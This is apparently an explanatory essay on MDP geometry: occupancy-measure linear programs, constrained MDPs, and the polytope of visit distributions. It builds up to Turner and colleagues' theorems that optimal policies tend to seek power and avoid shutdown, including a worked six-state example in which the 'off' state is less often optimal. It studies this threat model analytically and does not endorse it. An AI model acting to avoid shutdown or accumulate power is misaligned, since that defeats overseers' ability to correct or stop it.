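The linear programs are almost as old as Markov decision processes. In *Linear Programming and Sequential Decision Models*, Manne (1959) took as unknowns the joint probabilities of being in state i and making decision j. These unknowns belong to the program over visits, although Cevher's slides credit Manne with the program over value functions. The journal version, *Linear Programming and Sequential Decisions*, appeared in 1960 with an illustration from inventory control. A short note in the same issue, *On the Optimality of Pure Strategies*, used the properties of linear programs to prove that some optimal solution involves no randomising.

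Manne's program concerned long-run average cost. According to Kallenberg's *Derman's book as inspiration* (2013), d'Epenoux introduced the discounted version, also in 1960. D'Epenoux's 1963 article in English, *A Probabilistic Production and Inventory Problem*, combined linear programming with dynamic programming, which computes values step by step. Cyrus Derman's *On Sequential Decisions and Markov Chains* (1962) showed that linear programs yield the optimal rules for several control problems.

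The average-reward case was harder. Manne's version has no starting weights and requires only that the visits balance and sum to 1. This works when every policy eventually moves the agent through all the states, which isn't true in the six-state example. There, the program would put all the visits on O, the state with the highest reward, even for an agent that starts at H and can never reach O. Eric Denardo and Bennett Fox fixed this in 1968 by adding starting weights and a second set of unknowns. Derman said in his 1970 book that nobody had yet treated the dual program satisfactorily for such processes. Kallenberg recalls that this remark set the direction of his doctoral work, which supplied a treatment.

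Martin Puterman's textbook made the discounted programs standard material, and Cevher refers readers to its section 6.9, as do Neu and Okolo. Sources differ on which program they call the primal and which the dual. Neu and Okolo start from the program over visits and call the program over values its dual. Either choice is correct, since taking the dual twice returns the original program.

For a long time, reinforcement learning made little use of visit distributions. Wang and colleagues wrote in 2007 that researchers had treated them only in passing, and developed visit-based counterparts to the standard value-based algorithms. Their 2008 paper argues that this approach helps when quantities are approximated, because estimated values can grow without bound during learning, whereas a visit distribution that sums to 1 can't. Turner and colleagues cite the 2007 paper and call the area "interesting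 and underexplored".

Cevher points out that the time needed to solve the programs grows polynomially with the number of states and actions but doesn't grow with 1/(1 − γ), as it does for the usual iterative methods. The programs therefore work well for computing the policies of patient agents. However, the dual program has one unknown for every state-action pair, which makes it impractical for a large environment. Neu and Okolo propose a smaller, relaxed version that describes state-action pairs by a limited number of features.

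### Constraints, where the linear program is still the natural tool

Linear programs over occupancy measures are still regularly used for problems with side conditions, such as a limit on fuel or on time spent somewhere dangerous. Each limited quantity is a weighted sum of visits, just as total reward is, so each limit adds one linear inequality to the dual program. Milosevic and Scherf note that the problem stays a linear program unless the objective or a limit is nonlinear.

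Suppose the agent may make at most 0.3 discounted visits to B. Going right twice exceeds this limit, with 0.5 visits. The visits to B are ½(1 − p) − q, and the objective is still 0.6 − 0.1p − 0.9q. Raising p by 0.4 reduces the visits to 0.3 and lowers the objective by 0.04, while raising q by 0.2 gives the same reduction but lowers the objective by 0.18. The best policy therefore goes left at S with probability 0.4 and otherwise goes right twice, and it earns 0.56. No deterministic policy within the limit earns more than 0.5.

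So a deterministic optimal policy is no longer guaranteed once there are constraints, as Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) stress for tasks of fixed length in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*. The step-by-step argument for that guarantee also fails, because the best action in a state now depends on how much of the allowance the agent's other choices use up. But little randomising is needed. In *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with an absorbing state*, Piunovskiy and Zhang (2024) show for a broad class of models that with J constraints an optimal solution mixes at most J + 1 deterministic policies. The example has one constraint and mixes two policies.

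For a limit c between 0 and 0.5, the best value is 0.5 + 0.2c, so each extra unit of time allowed in B adds 0.2. If the designer replaces the limit with a penalty of 0.2 per visit to B, going right twice earns 0.15 + 0.35 = 0.5, the same as going left. The agent is indifferent between the two, so the penalty alone doesn't make it mix them in the proportion that is optimal under the limit.

Something similar happens when an agent has to learn the environment as it goes. Efroni and colleagues compare algorithms that solve the linear program directly with algorithms that adjust a penalty weight on each constraint. They can bound the sum of all violations during learning for the direct algorithms, but only the net total for the penalty-based ones, where a violation in one episode may cancel against slack in another. They leave open whether a better analysis would remove this difference.

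## Which reachable visit distributions can ever be the best choice?

Deterministic policies give three visit distributions from S in the six-state example, and randomised policies give infinitely many more, none of which can earn more reward than the best of the three. In some environments, even a deterministic policy can have a visit distribution that is never the single best choice under any reward function, and the power-seeking proofs can ignore such distributions.

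### All policies together fill a polytope

The convex hull of some points is the set of all their weighted averages, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. The hull of finitely many points is a polytope, such as a triangle or a cube. A corner of a polytope is a point that isn't an average of other points in it.

The visit distributions of all policies from a state s, including randomised policies and policies with memory, form exactly the convex hull of F(s).

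Any weighted average of two occupancy measures is also reachable. The flow constraints are linear, so the average satisfies them, and every solution of the constraints is the occupancy measure of some policy. An agent can achieve the average by tossing a weighted coin before it starts and then following one of the two policies throughout.

No policy has a visit distribution outside the hull. Suppose one had such a distribution, g. Let c be the point of the hull closest to g, and let r = g − c be the reward vector. Then g·r exceeds c·r by the squared distance between g and c. No point of the hull scores higher than c under r, since a small step from c towards such a point would end at a hull point closer to g. This policy would therefore earn more under r than every deterministic policy, which is impossible because some deterministic policy is always optimal.

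The same argument works for occupancy measures, with rewards on state-action pairs. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* states this version and adds that the polytope lies in an affine space of dimension |S|(|A| − 1), where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The six-state example has twelve state-action pairs and six flow constraints, which leaves six dimensions. When the state and action spaces are infinite and there is no discounting, some policies may have infinite occupancy measures. Piunovskiy and Zhang prove that even then, every finite corner comes from a deterministic stationary policy.

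### A square of policies and a triangle of vectors

Write f_O, f_A and f_B for the three vectors in F(S), after the terminal state where each route ends. Let a be the chance that the agent goes left at S, and b the chance that it goes left at H. The choices elsewhere don't affect the visits to any state, so each policy corresponds to a point (a, b) in a square with sides of length 1. Its visit distribution is

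f = a·f_O + (1 − a)b·f_A + (1 − a)(1 − b)·f_B.

The three weights sum to 1, so f lies in the triangle with corners f_O, f_A and f_B, and every point of the triangle is a possible f. The corner (0, 0) of the square maps to f_B and the corner (0, 1) to f_A. The whole edge a = 1 maps to f_O, because there the agent always goes left and never uses its rule for H. Everywhere else the map from the square to the triangle is one-to-one.

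The map from the square to the triangle also bends some straight lines. The centre of the square is halfway between (0, 0) and (1, 1), but it maps to the point with weights ½, ¼ and ¼, which isn't on the straight line from f_B to f_O. An agent that tosses a single coin to choose between those two routes has a visit distribution on that line, because it never goes to A. This bending is why the value of a policy contained a product of a and b, and why the linear program uses visits as its unknowns.

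### Non-dominated vectors are the corners

Turner and colleagues call a visit distribution f in F(s) non-dominated if, for some reward vector r and some discount rate γ strictly between 0 and 1,

f·r > f′·r for every other f′ in F(s).

The inequality is strict, so f must be the single best choice for at least one reward function, and a vector that only ties for best is dominated.

At a fixed γ, the vectors that are strictly best for some r are exactly the corners of the hull of F(s). Suppose f is strictly best for r. Every other vector has a lower value under r, so any average of them does too. Then f can't be such an average, so it is a corner. Now suppose f is a corner. It lies outside the hull of the other vectors. Let c be the closest point of that hull to f, and let r = f − c. By the closest-point argument, f has a higher value under r than any other vector.

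This shows how to construct a reward function that makes a chosen corner best. By symmetry, the closest point to f_O on the edge between f_A and f_B is the midpoint. At γ = ½, subtracting that midpoint from f_O gives rewards of 0 for S, ½ for C, −½ for H, ½ for O, and −¼ for each of A and B. Going left then has value ½, and both routes on the right have value −⅜.

The definition allows any discount rate, so the set of non-dominated vectors might seem to depend on which rate one picks. Turner and colleagues prove that it doesn't, by showing how to change the discount rate without changing the optimal policies. Suppose R has optimal values V* at γ. For another rate γ′, define

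R′(s) = V*(s) − γ′ · (the largest average of V* over next states that any action offers at s).

V* then satisfies the optimality equation for R′ at γ′, so it is also the optimal value function for that problem. In both problems, an action is optimal exactly when it leads to the highest average V* over next states. The two problems therefore have the same optimal policies, and any route that is uniquely best in one is uniquely best in the other.

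For example, rewards of 1 for O, 0.3 for H, 0.9 for B and 0 elsewhere gave the values 0.6, 1, 1.2, 2, 0 and 1.8 for S, C, H, O, A and B at γ = ½. The rewards that keep these values at γ′ = 0.9 are −0.48, −0.8, −0.42, 0.2, 0 and 0.18, in the same order. Staying in B is still worth 0.18/0.1 = 1.8, and going right at S is still worth 0.6. Going left at S is worth −0.48 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.42, so going right remains the only best action there.

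### Optimal value is the largest of finitely many linear functions

For a fixed f, the value f·r is linear in the rewards, so V*(s) is the maximum of finitely many linear functions. With the rewards just used and an adjustable reward t for O, the three routes at γ = ½ have values ½t, 0.15 and 0.6. So V*(S) is 0.6 until t reaches 1.2 and ½t after that. As a function of all the rewards, V*(S) is piecewise linear and convex.

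Leaving out the dominated vectors doesn't change this maximum. Each is an average of corners, so its value is an average of their values and can't exceed the largest. V*(s) is therefore the largest value of f·r over the non-dominated vectors alone. Turner and colleagues suggest that this may help to compute optimal values for many reward functions in the same environment. Their proof, which doesn't use geometry, starts from any r at which several vectors tie for best and changes it very slightly. Almost every small change leaves a single best vector, which is therefore non-dominated. If the change is small enough, that vector is one of those that tied at r.

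### Alternating between two rooms

All three vectors in the six-state example are corners, so none is dominated. Turner and colleagues give a dominated example in their paper's running case study. Part of that case study has two states, here called X and Y, and at each step the agent can stay where it is or move to the other state. From X, the deterministic policies give three visit distributions.

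| Policy from X | Visits to X | Visits to Y | At γ = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 1/(1 − γ) | 0 | 2 and 0 |
| Move, then stay | 1 | γ/(1 − γ) | 1 and 1 |
| Alternate forever | 1/(1 − γ²) | γ/(1 − γ²) | 4/3 and 2/3 |

The visit distribution for alternating is a weighted average of the other two. "Stay" never visits Y, so the weight w on "move, then stay" must satisfy w · γ/(1 − γ) = γ/(1 − γ²). This gives w = 1/(1 + γ), which leaves γ/(1 + γ) for "stay". The visits to X then match as well, since the total is the same for every visit distribution. At γ = ½ the weights are ⅔ and ⅓.

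So alternating is never the single best choice. An agent that prefers X should stay there, and one that prefers Y should move to Y and stay. If the two rewards are equal, all three policies tie.

The result depends on what else the agent can do. The same case study also has a pair of states where the agent can stay in one but must leave the other immediately. If the agent starts in the state where it can stay, it has two possible visit distributions, and both are corners. Alternating between the states is now the best way to collect a high reward from the one it must leave.

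### Rewards on states and rewards on actions

If we count state-action pairs, alternating between X and Y is a corner after all. The discounted counts at γ = ½ are as follows.

| Policy from X | X, stay | X, move | Y, stay | Y, move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Move, then stay | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Alternate forever | 0 | 4/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| ⅔ of "move, then stay" plus ⅓ of "stay" | ⅔ | ⅔ | ⅔ | 0 |

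The last two rows differ, although both give 4/3 visits to X and ⅔ to Y when summed over actions. A reward of 1 for every move gives them different values. Under that reward, alternating is worth 2, moving once is worth 1, and staying is worth 0. A courier paid by the trip has this kind of reward function, which cannot be written as a reward on the two rooms alone.

The occupancy measure of every deterministic policy is a corner of the state-action polytope. Suppose such a measure x is an average of two occupancy measures. Occupancy measures have no negative entries, so both must be 0 wherever x is 0. Both therefore come from policies that take the same action as the original policy in every state it visits. All three policies have the same starting distribution, so they produce the same visits, and the three measures are equal.

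Summing over actions projects the state-action polytope onto a smaller one. Several corners may map to the same point, and others may map to points between corners. In the six-state example, the eight state-action corners become three, and alternating between X and Y maps to a point partway along an edge. Which options count as non-dominated therefore depends on whether rewards attach to states, as Turner and colleagues assume, or to state-action pairs. In the example, four corners start with left and four with right if rewards attach to state-action pairs, but only one starts with left and two with right if rewards attach to states.

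### The cone of rewards for each corner

Each corner is best for a certain set of reward functions. In the six-state example at γ = ½, the visits to S are the same for every route, and the other visits are all ½. Comparing the three values gives these conditions.

| Best vector | Condition on the rewards |
|---|---|
| f_O | R(C) + R(O) ≥ R(H) + R(A) and R(C) + R(O) ≥ R(H) + R(B) |
| f_A | R(H) + R(A) ≥ R(C) + R(O) and R(A) ≥ R(B) |
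| f_B | R(H) + R(B) ≥ R(C) + R(O) and R(B) ≥ R(A) |

Each of these sets is a convex cone, so multiplying a reward function in it by a positive number, or adding two of its reward functions, gives another in the same cone. Adding the same constant to every reward also keeps the function in its cone, because all visit distributions have the same total. Together the cones cover every reward function, and they overlap only where two or more visit distributions tie for best.

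The reward vectors for which two distinct visit distributions tie lie on a flat surface with no thickness, like a plane in ordinary space, so a reward function drawn from a continuous distribution has probability 0 of lying on it. Alternating between X and Y is among the best choices only if R(X) = R(Y), so this also has probability 0.

If a non-dominated vector f is strictly best for a reward vector r, it stays strictly best when every reward changes slightly, so its cone has nonzero volume. Turner and colleagues deduce that f is strictly best with positive probability whenever the reward distribution can produce every combination of rewards within some range, however narrow. Shrinking r and adding a constant can fit it inside that range without changing which vector is best.

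### How often is going right best?

Suppose the six rewards are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. At γ = ½, going right at S is optimal when

R(C) + R(O) ≤ R(H) + M,

where M is the larger of R(A) and R(B). The probability of this is 37/60, or about 0.617.

The derivation starts with M fixed at m, so the condition becomes R(C) + R(O) + (1 − R(H)) ≤ 1 + m. Since 1 − R(H) is also uniform between 0 and 1, the left side is a sum of three independent uniform numbers. The probability given M = m is therefore the volume of the part of a unit cube where the three coordinates sum to at most 1 + m.

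Without the walls of the cube, this region would be a tetrahedron of volume (1 + m)³/6. It sticks out of the cube in three places, where one coordinate exceeds 1, and each piece that sticks out is a smaller tetrahedron of volume m³/6. The pieces don't overlap, because two coordinates can't both exceed 1 when the sum is at most 2. The volume left is

((1 + m)³ − 3m³)/6 = (1 + 3m + 3m² − 2m³)/6.

It remains to average over m. Both R(A) and R(B) are below m with probability m², so M has density 2m. Hence

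P(right is optimal) = ∫₀¹ 2m · (1 + 3m + 3m² − 2m³)/6 dm
= ⅓ (½ + 1 + ¾ − ⅖)
= 37/60.

By symmetry, f_A and f_B are each best with probability 37/120. f_O is best with probability 46/120, the highest of the three. Right is still more likely than left to be the best action, because its two cones have a combined probability of 74/120.

The probability that right is optimal would be the same for rewards spread uniformly over any other range, since scaling and shifting rewards don't change the cones. It depends on the discount rate, because the cones change shape with γ even though the corners are the same at every γ between 0 and 1. Near γ = 0, the probability is close to ½ because only the rewards of C and H matter. It also depends on the reward distribution, and is 0 if O always has reward 1 and every other state always has reward 0.

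### An earlier definition of non-domination

Turner and colleagues took the term "non-dominated" from work on uncertain rewards. Regan and Boutilier's *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (2010) considers a planner that knows the environment but has only partial information about what a user wants. The planner has a set of feasible reward functions, and a policy is non-dominated if it is optimal, possibly tied with others, for at least one of them.

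Turner and colleagues call their definition stricter than the 2010 one, but neither implies the other. Their inequality is stricter. If the 2010 definition allowed every reward function, every policy would count as non-dominated, because all policies tie when every reward is 0. But the 2010 definition is more demanding about the reward function, which must come from the feasible set. If the planner knows that B is worth more than A, going right and then left in the six-state example is dominated in the 2010 sense, although f_A is still a corner.

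Regan and Boutilier's definition also serves a different purpose. They wanted a policy with small worst-case regret, meaning that it never falls far short of the best policy for the user's actual rewards. The worst case always involves a comparison with a non-dominated policy, so a list of these policies speeds up the search. Their algorithm starts with one policy on the list and tests changes to a single action. For each change, it solves a small linear program to check whether the changed policy beats every policy on the list under some feasible reward function. If so, the algorithm adds an optimal policy for that reward function.

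The number of non-dominated policies depended mainly on how freely the rewards could vary. In random environments with 64 states, the average was about 2 when two numbers determined the rewards, 10 with four, 760 with six and 6,116 with eight. The number of states mattered much less. When the reward was a sum of two parts, each set by one yes-or-no feature of the state, increasing the number of states from 4 to 64 raised the average only from about 3 to 11. Making rewards depend only on the state can similarly reduce how many corners of the state-action polytope can be the best choice, because it also limits how rewards can differ. In a follow-up paper, *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, Regan and Boutilier concede that the full list of non-dominated policies is generally too long to be much help, and they prune it as the user reveals more.

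### The same geometry in other work

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Jacek Karwowski and colleagues) uses the state-action polytope to study agents that optimise an imperfect proxy for the true reward. It treats the two rewards as directions and measures the angle between them, after removing differences that can't affect the ranking of policies. As the agent optimises harder, its occupancy measure moves through the polytope and then along the boundary, where it may turn towards a corner that is worse for the true reward.

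The six-state example shows the effect at γ = ½. Suppose the true rewards are 1 for O, 0.3 for H and 0.9 for B, and the proxy overstates the reward for O as 1.3. Under the proxy, left is slightly better than right at S, but going left at H is still a large mistake. An agent that chooses at random earns a true value of 0.4375. If it gradually favours actions that the proxy rates higher, it first stops going left at H, and its true value rises to about 0.54. With more optimisation it also settles on left at S, and its true value falls to 0.5. Karwowski and colleagues found such a drop in 19.3 per cent of their experiments on grids, trees and random environments. They made the proxies by blending randomly drawn pairs of reward functions, so the percentage depends on that choice as well as on the geometry.

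The faces of the polytope are its corners, edges and higher-dimensional flat sides. In the triangle, the edge from f_A to f_B contains the visit distributions of all agents that always go right at S. In a finite process, the smallest face containing a given occupancy measure consists of all occupancy measures that use only actions that measure uses. *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes* (Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau, 2025) describes the faces for processes that may have infinitely many states.

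They also prove that for any policy and any d reward functions, some mixture of at most d + 1 deterministic policies gets the same d scores. In the six-state example, the agent that chooses at random has a true value of 0.4375 and makes 0.125 discounted visits to B. Matching both scores takes a mixture of all three routes, with weights ½, ¼ and ¼. The best policy under a limit on visits to B needed only two routes, because an optimal point lies on an edge of the triangle.

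## Why do the theorems compare sets of visit distributions and not policies?

In the six-state example, the agent has more options on the right than on the left, but counting policies doesn't capture this. At any given state, each action is taken by the same number of deterministic policies. If there are n states with m actions in each, fixing the action at one state leaves m choices at each of the other n − 1 states, so m^(n−1) policies take that action. In the example, 2⁵ = 32 policies go left at S and 32 go right, and the two counts would still be equal however many rooms lay beyond H.

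Counting policies by where they end is misleading. From S, 32 policies end in the off state O, 16 in A and 16 in B, so O looks like the most common destination. But this counts "left at S, left at H" and "left at S, right at H" as two ways of going left, although both produce the same visits from S.

The count also changes when an action is duplicated. Suppose every state gets a third action that does exactly what left does. There are then 3⁶ = 729 policies, and 486 of them go to C, although the agent can do nothing new. F(S) still has three members. Turner and colleagues call two actions equivalent at a state if they have the same transition probabilities there, and policies that differ only in which equivalent action they choose have the same visit distributions.

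### Relabelling the states

Visit distributions are also easier to work with algebraically. They have the linearity that made the linear program possible, and relabelling the states only permutes the entries of f.

A permutation of the states can be written as a matrix P with a single 1 in each row and column and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying a vector by P moves its entries to new positions without changing them. Take the permutation that swaps C with H and O with A, leaving S and B alone. With the entries in the order S, C, H, O, A, B,

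f_O = (1, γ, 0, γ²/(1 − γ), 0, 0)
Pf_O = (1, 0, γ, 0, γ²/(1 − γ), 0) = f_A.

If we reorder the rewards in the same way, each entry of f is still multiplied by the same reward, so (Pf)·(Pr) = f·r. For example, give O reward 1, H reward 0.3, B reward 0.9 and the other states 0. At γ = ½, going left is worth ½. After the swap, A has reward 1, C has 0.3 and H has 0, and the route to A is worth ½.

A visit distribution already includes the effects of the transition function, so we can rearrange its entries and check whether some policy produces the resulting vector. Relabeling policies does not have the same effect. The swap leaves S alone, so a policy that goes left at S still does so, and the agent still arrives in C. The swap is also not a symmetry of the environment, because H has two exits and C has only one.

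### Restricted sets and copies

To compare two actions, Turner and colleagues split F(s) according to what the policy does at some state s′. The restricted set F(s | π(s′) = a) contains the visit distributions from s that come from policies taking action a at s′. In the example,

F(S | π(S) = left) = {f_O}
F(S | π(S) = right) = {f_A, f_B}.

If the choice occurs at a state other than the starting state, the sets can overlap. F(S | π(H) = left) is {f_O, f_A} and F(S | π(H) = right) is {f_O, f_B}. Both contain f_O because a policy that goes left at S can choose left or right at H.

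One set of vectors contains a copy of another if some relabelling carries the second set into the first and restores the original labels when applied twice. Swapping C with H and O with A is such a relabelling, and it carries {f_O} into {f_A, f_B}. The same swap works at every discount rate, as the theorem for all γ requires. Swapping C with H and O with B also works, and carries f_O to f_B. {f_O} contains no copy of {f_A, f_B}, because a relabelling sends different vectors to different vectors and {f_O} has only one.

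The copy condition depends on when the agent arrives as well as how many places it can go, so comparing the sizes of the two sets isn't enough. In the five-state variant, which omits C, the left route has entries 1 for S and γ/(1 − γ) for O, while each right route has entries 1, γ and γ²/(1 − γ). The sets still have one and two members, but neither contains a copy of the other, because a relabelling can't turn two non-zero entries into three.

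### POWER

Turner and colleagues define POWER at a state as a rescaled average of the best attainable value over a distribution of reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[the largest of (f − e_s)·r over f in F(s)],

where e_s has 1 for s and 0 elsewhere. The result is on the scale of a single reward.

An early version of the paper gives a practical interpretation of average optimal value. If an agent receives new tasks at intervals, drawn from a known distribution, and has enough time between them to go wherever it likes, it should wait in the state where this average is highest.

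Let the six rewards be independent and uniform between 0 and 1. From C, the agent can only go to O and stay there, so the scaled expression inside the average is R(O), and POWER at C is 1/2. From H, the agent goes to whichever of A and B has the higher reward. The largest of n independent uniform draws averages n/(n + 1), so POWER at H is 2/3. Both values hold at every discount rate.

POWER at S does depend on γ, because the agent collects the reward of C or H on the way. After scaling, the left route is worth (1 − γ)R(C) + γR(O), and the better right route is worth (1 − γ)R(H) + γM, where M is the larger of R(A) and R(B). The average of the larger of these two is

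- 2/3 as γ approaches 0, when only C and H matter
- 79/120, or about 0.658, at γ = ½
- 3/4 as γ approaches 1, when the agent is choosing among three terminal states.

The dip in the middle occurs because each route at γ = ½ is worth the average of two rewards. Averages vary less than single rewards do, so there is less to gain from picking the best route.

With independent, identically distributed rewards, POWER is never below the average reward, and it equals that average exactly when the state has only one visit distribution. It is highest when the agent can reach every state in one step and stay there, which for six states with uniform rewards would give 6/7. POWER is lower when the agent has to wait before it can choose. If a one-way corridor led to H, where POWER is 2/3, POWER at the corridor's entrance would be (1 − γ) · ½ + γ · 2/3, or 7/12 at γ = ½.

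An action seeks more POWER than another if the average POWER of the state it leads to is higher. Going right at S therefore seeks more POWER than going left. But this describes only one choice in one state, and from H the agent moves on to A or B, where POWER is only ½. Turner and colleagues compare this to earning money in order to spend it.

POWER assumes that the agent can find the best policy for any reward function. Some policy has you buy the winning lottery ticket, but few people would say that you have the power to win the lottery. An appendix to the paper therefore defines a second version of POWER that uses the policy the agent would actually follow. Its example has five terminal states, two of which the agent can reach only by finding one particular action among 10^(10^10). With uniform rewards and γ close to 1, an agent that acts at random scores ½ and one that knows how to reach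 three of the terminal states scores 3/4. One that knows how to reach all five scores 5/6, so an agent can gain power by learning, without moving.

### Optimality probability

POWER measures how good a state is on average, but predicting what an agent will do requires knowing how often an action is optimal. An action's optimality probability at a state is the probability that it is optimal there for a reward function drawn from the reward distribution. The optimality probability of a set of visit distributions is the probability that at least one member is optimal.

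With independent uniform rewards and γ = ½, f_O is more likely to be optimal than either f_A or f_B, so comparing single vectors would favor the route to the off state. The theorems instead compare the set {f_O} with the set {f_A, f_B}, and the second set has the higher optimality probability, 37/60. This is the correct comparison for the choice at S because an agent that goes right doesn't have to choose between A and B until it reaches H.

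If ties have positive probability, the optimality probabilities of two actions can add up to more than 1. For example, when every state always has the same reward, left and right both have optimality probability 1.

An action can seek more POWER without being more probably optimal, so the theorems linking the two are not trivial. Turner and colleagues give an example with uniform rewards and γ = 1, in which one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another leads to a state with POWER 2/3. The more powerful state gives access to all of the other's long-run options and one more, but it is a detour on the way to the options they share. Going there is therefore optimal only if the extra option is the best of the three, which has probability 1/3. Going to the less powerful state is optimal with probability 2/3.

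Having more visit distributions isn't enough either. In an example from the early version, going up leads straight to a terminal state U. Going right leads through two corridor states, K and L, to a choice of two terminal states. The rewards are independent and lean towards high values, with probability x² of being below x. If M is the larger of the last two rewards, going up is optimal when

R(U) ≥ (1 − γ)R(K) + γ(1 − γ)R(L) + γ²M.

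The chance that R(U) is at least y is 1 − y², so the probability is 1 minus the average square of the right-hand side. At γ = 0.12 this is about 0.51. The paper gives 0.91, which seems to be a mistake, but the side with one visit distribution is still slightly more likely to be best than the side with two. The right-hand side is an average of several rewards, so it is less likely to be extremely high. There is no copy in this environment or in the five-state variant.

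### Orbits and "most"

A suitable reward distribution can make almost any state look powerful. If O always has reward 1 and every other state always has reward 0, then POWER is 1 at C and 0 at H. Someone who wanted to show that agents seek shutdown could start from this distribution and make no error in the calculation.

Turner and colleagues deal with this by considering each distribution over reward functions together with all its relabellings. The orbit of a reward function is the set of reward functions obtained by permuting the rewards among the states. The orbit of a distribution is defined in the same way, and a single reward function counts as a distribution that always produces it. The reward function in the last paragraph has an orbit of six, one for each state that could have the reward of 1. At γ = ½, these six compare as follows.

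| State with reward 1 | Value of left | Best value of right | Better at S | POWER at C | POWER at H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 1 | 1 | tie | 0 | 0 |
| C | ½ | 0 | left | 0 | 0 |
| H | 0 | ½ | right | 0 | 0 |
| O | ½ | 0 | left | 1 | 0 |
| A | 0 | ½ | right | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | ½ | right | 0 | 1 |

Going right is strictly better for three members of the orbit, and going left is strictly better for two. POWER is strictly higher at H for two members and at C for one.

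In the theorems, a statement such as "right is at least as probably optimal as left" holds for "most" distributions if, in every orbit, at least as many members strictly favour right as strictly favour left. Any remaining members are ties, so right is at least as probably optimal as left for at least half of each orbit.

Assigning the six different rewards 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 gives a larger orbit, with 6! = 720 assignments. At γ = ½, left is better when R(C) + R(O) is more than R(H) + M. Right is strictly better in 396 of the assignments, left is strictly better in 212, and the two tie in 112. The theorem guarantees only that right is strictly better in at least as many assignments as left.

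Every reward function belongs to exactly one orbit, and the inequality must hold in each orbit. So it cannot reverse for any family of goals once we include every relabelling, even if the family started with only goals that reward a single state or goals with small differences between rewards. The inequality does not establish that the relabelled versions deserve equal weight, which critics have questioned.

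### From independent rewards to orbits

The early version of the paper did not use orbits, and instead assumed that each state's reward was drawn independently from the same continuous distribution on the range 0 to 1. Turner and colleagues explained that without this assumption they "could not prove much of interest", because a tailored distribution could favour any action. They accepted that real goals don't look like independent draws, but suspected that the conclusion would hold for more plausible goals. Their examples were cleaning a room, making coffee and creating a vaccine for a deadly virus, none of which a deactivated agent can do.

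That was an intuition about a few tasks, and the assumption of independent rewards was easy to criticize because real rewards are rarely independent across states. For example, two states that differ only in the position of a chair usually have nearly the same reward.

Both versions of the theorems relabel the states. If rewards are independent and identically distributed, relabelling the states doesn't change the reward distribution, so two sets of visit distributions that match after relabelling have the same optimality probability. For other reward distributions, relabelling can produce a different distribution. The later version counts these relabelled distributions instead of ruling them out. It also requires a relabelling that is its own inverse, whereas the earlier version allowed any permutation.

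The old setting, in which rewards are independent and identically distributed, is now a special case. The orbit of such a distribution contains only the distribution itself, so a result that holds for most of the orbit holds for that distribution. The general theorem therefore implies that going right at S is at least as likely to be optimal as going left for every such distribution, at every discount rate. The figure of 37/60 for uniform rewards is one example.

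The change to orbits made the results less precise. With independent rewards, the early version could often give numbers. In its case study, an agent can choose among eleven states and stay in whichever it prefers, and one of them represents shutdown. Each is equally likely to be the best place to stay, so an agent that cares enough about the future avoids shutdown for 10/11 of reward functions. The orbit result covers every distribution, but its basic guarantee is only that at least as many members of an orbit favor one side as favor the other. The later theorem is about all the ways of reassigning the same rewards, not about which one a designer is likely to choose, so it doesn't prove the early suspicion about coffee and vaccines.

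### Why not use empowerment?

Information-theoretic empowerment is an earlier formal measure of control, which Christoph Salge, Cornelius Glackin and Daniel Polani describe in a 2014 introduction. It is the largest possible mutual information between an agent's actions and what it observes n steps later. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In a deterministic environment with finitely many states, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of observations the agent can bring about at step n.

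In the six-state example, an agent that observes the state has one possible outcome from C and two from H, so empowerment is 0 bits at C and 1 bit at H for every n. POWER ranks the two states in the same order.

Turner and colleagues object that the choice of n is arbitrary. It ignores how much the agent cares about later steps, and the result may never converge as n grows. Consider a hub with two side rooms that each lead straight back to it. Starting from the hub, the agent can be in either room after an odd number of steps, which is 1 bit, but only in the hub after an even number, which is 0 bits. POWER instead changes smoothly with γ, and for uniform rewards it approaches 7/12 at the hub as γ approaches 1.

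"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" also objects that empowerment looks at one moment at a time. Suppose an agent chooses between two rooms, then moves to one of two final rooms, where it stays. In one building, each first room leads to its own final room. In another, each first room leads to both. At any step after the start, the agent could be in one of two rooms, so empowerment at the start is 1 bit in both buildings for every horizon n. But the second building lets the agent pick the best first room and the best final room separately. It has four visit distributions from the start, while the first building has two. At γ = ½ with uniform rewards, POWER at the start is 2/3 in the second building and about 0.617 in the first.

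The early version similarly criticized measures that count the states an agent can reach, because they treat a state the agent can only pass through the same as one where it can stay. Visit distributions distinguish the two because they count repeated visits.

The case against empowerment isn't decisive. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that empowerment could be repaired, for example by measuring the information between actions and whole sequences of states, and Turner's dissertation says only that POWER "seems better". Empowerment also has the advantage of not requiring a distribution over reward functions. But the theorems concern which actions are optimal, and POWER is an average of optimal values. The same sets of vectors therefore determine both POWER and optimality probability, so finding a copy of one action's set inside the other's is enough to compare the two actions on both measures.

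## How does the proof work, step by step?

Turner and colleagues state their results for every discount rate in two propositions. Both assume that one set of visit distributions contains a copy of another, meaning that some swap of state labels maps the second set into the first.

Proposition 6.6 compares two states, s and s′. If F(s) contains a copy of the non-dominated members of F(s′), then s has at least as much POWER as s′ for most reward distributions. Proposition 6.9 compares two actions, a and a′, at the same state s. If the visit distributions that start with a contain a copy of those that start with a′, then for most reward distributions a leads to at least as much POWER as a′ and is at least as likely to be optimal. Each of the two conclusions in Proposition 6.9 also requires a condition on which states the agent can reach.

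The POWER results cover reward distributions that keep rewards within a fixed range, which guarantees that the averages exist. The optimality result covers every reward distribution.

Much of the long proof appendix deals with limits and strict inequalities, but the main argument has four steps, each easy to check on the six-state example. In that example, the swap φ exchanges C with H and O with A, and leaves S and B alone. Relabelling a reward function r by φ gives φ·r, and relabelling a set of vectors X gives φ·X. The smaller set, U, is {f_O}, and the larger set, W, is {f_A, f_B}. The function best(X, r) is the largest value of x·r over the vectors x in X.

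### Relabelling vectors and rewards together changes nothing

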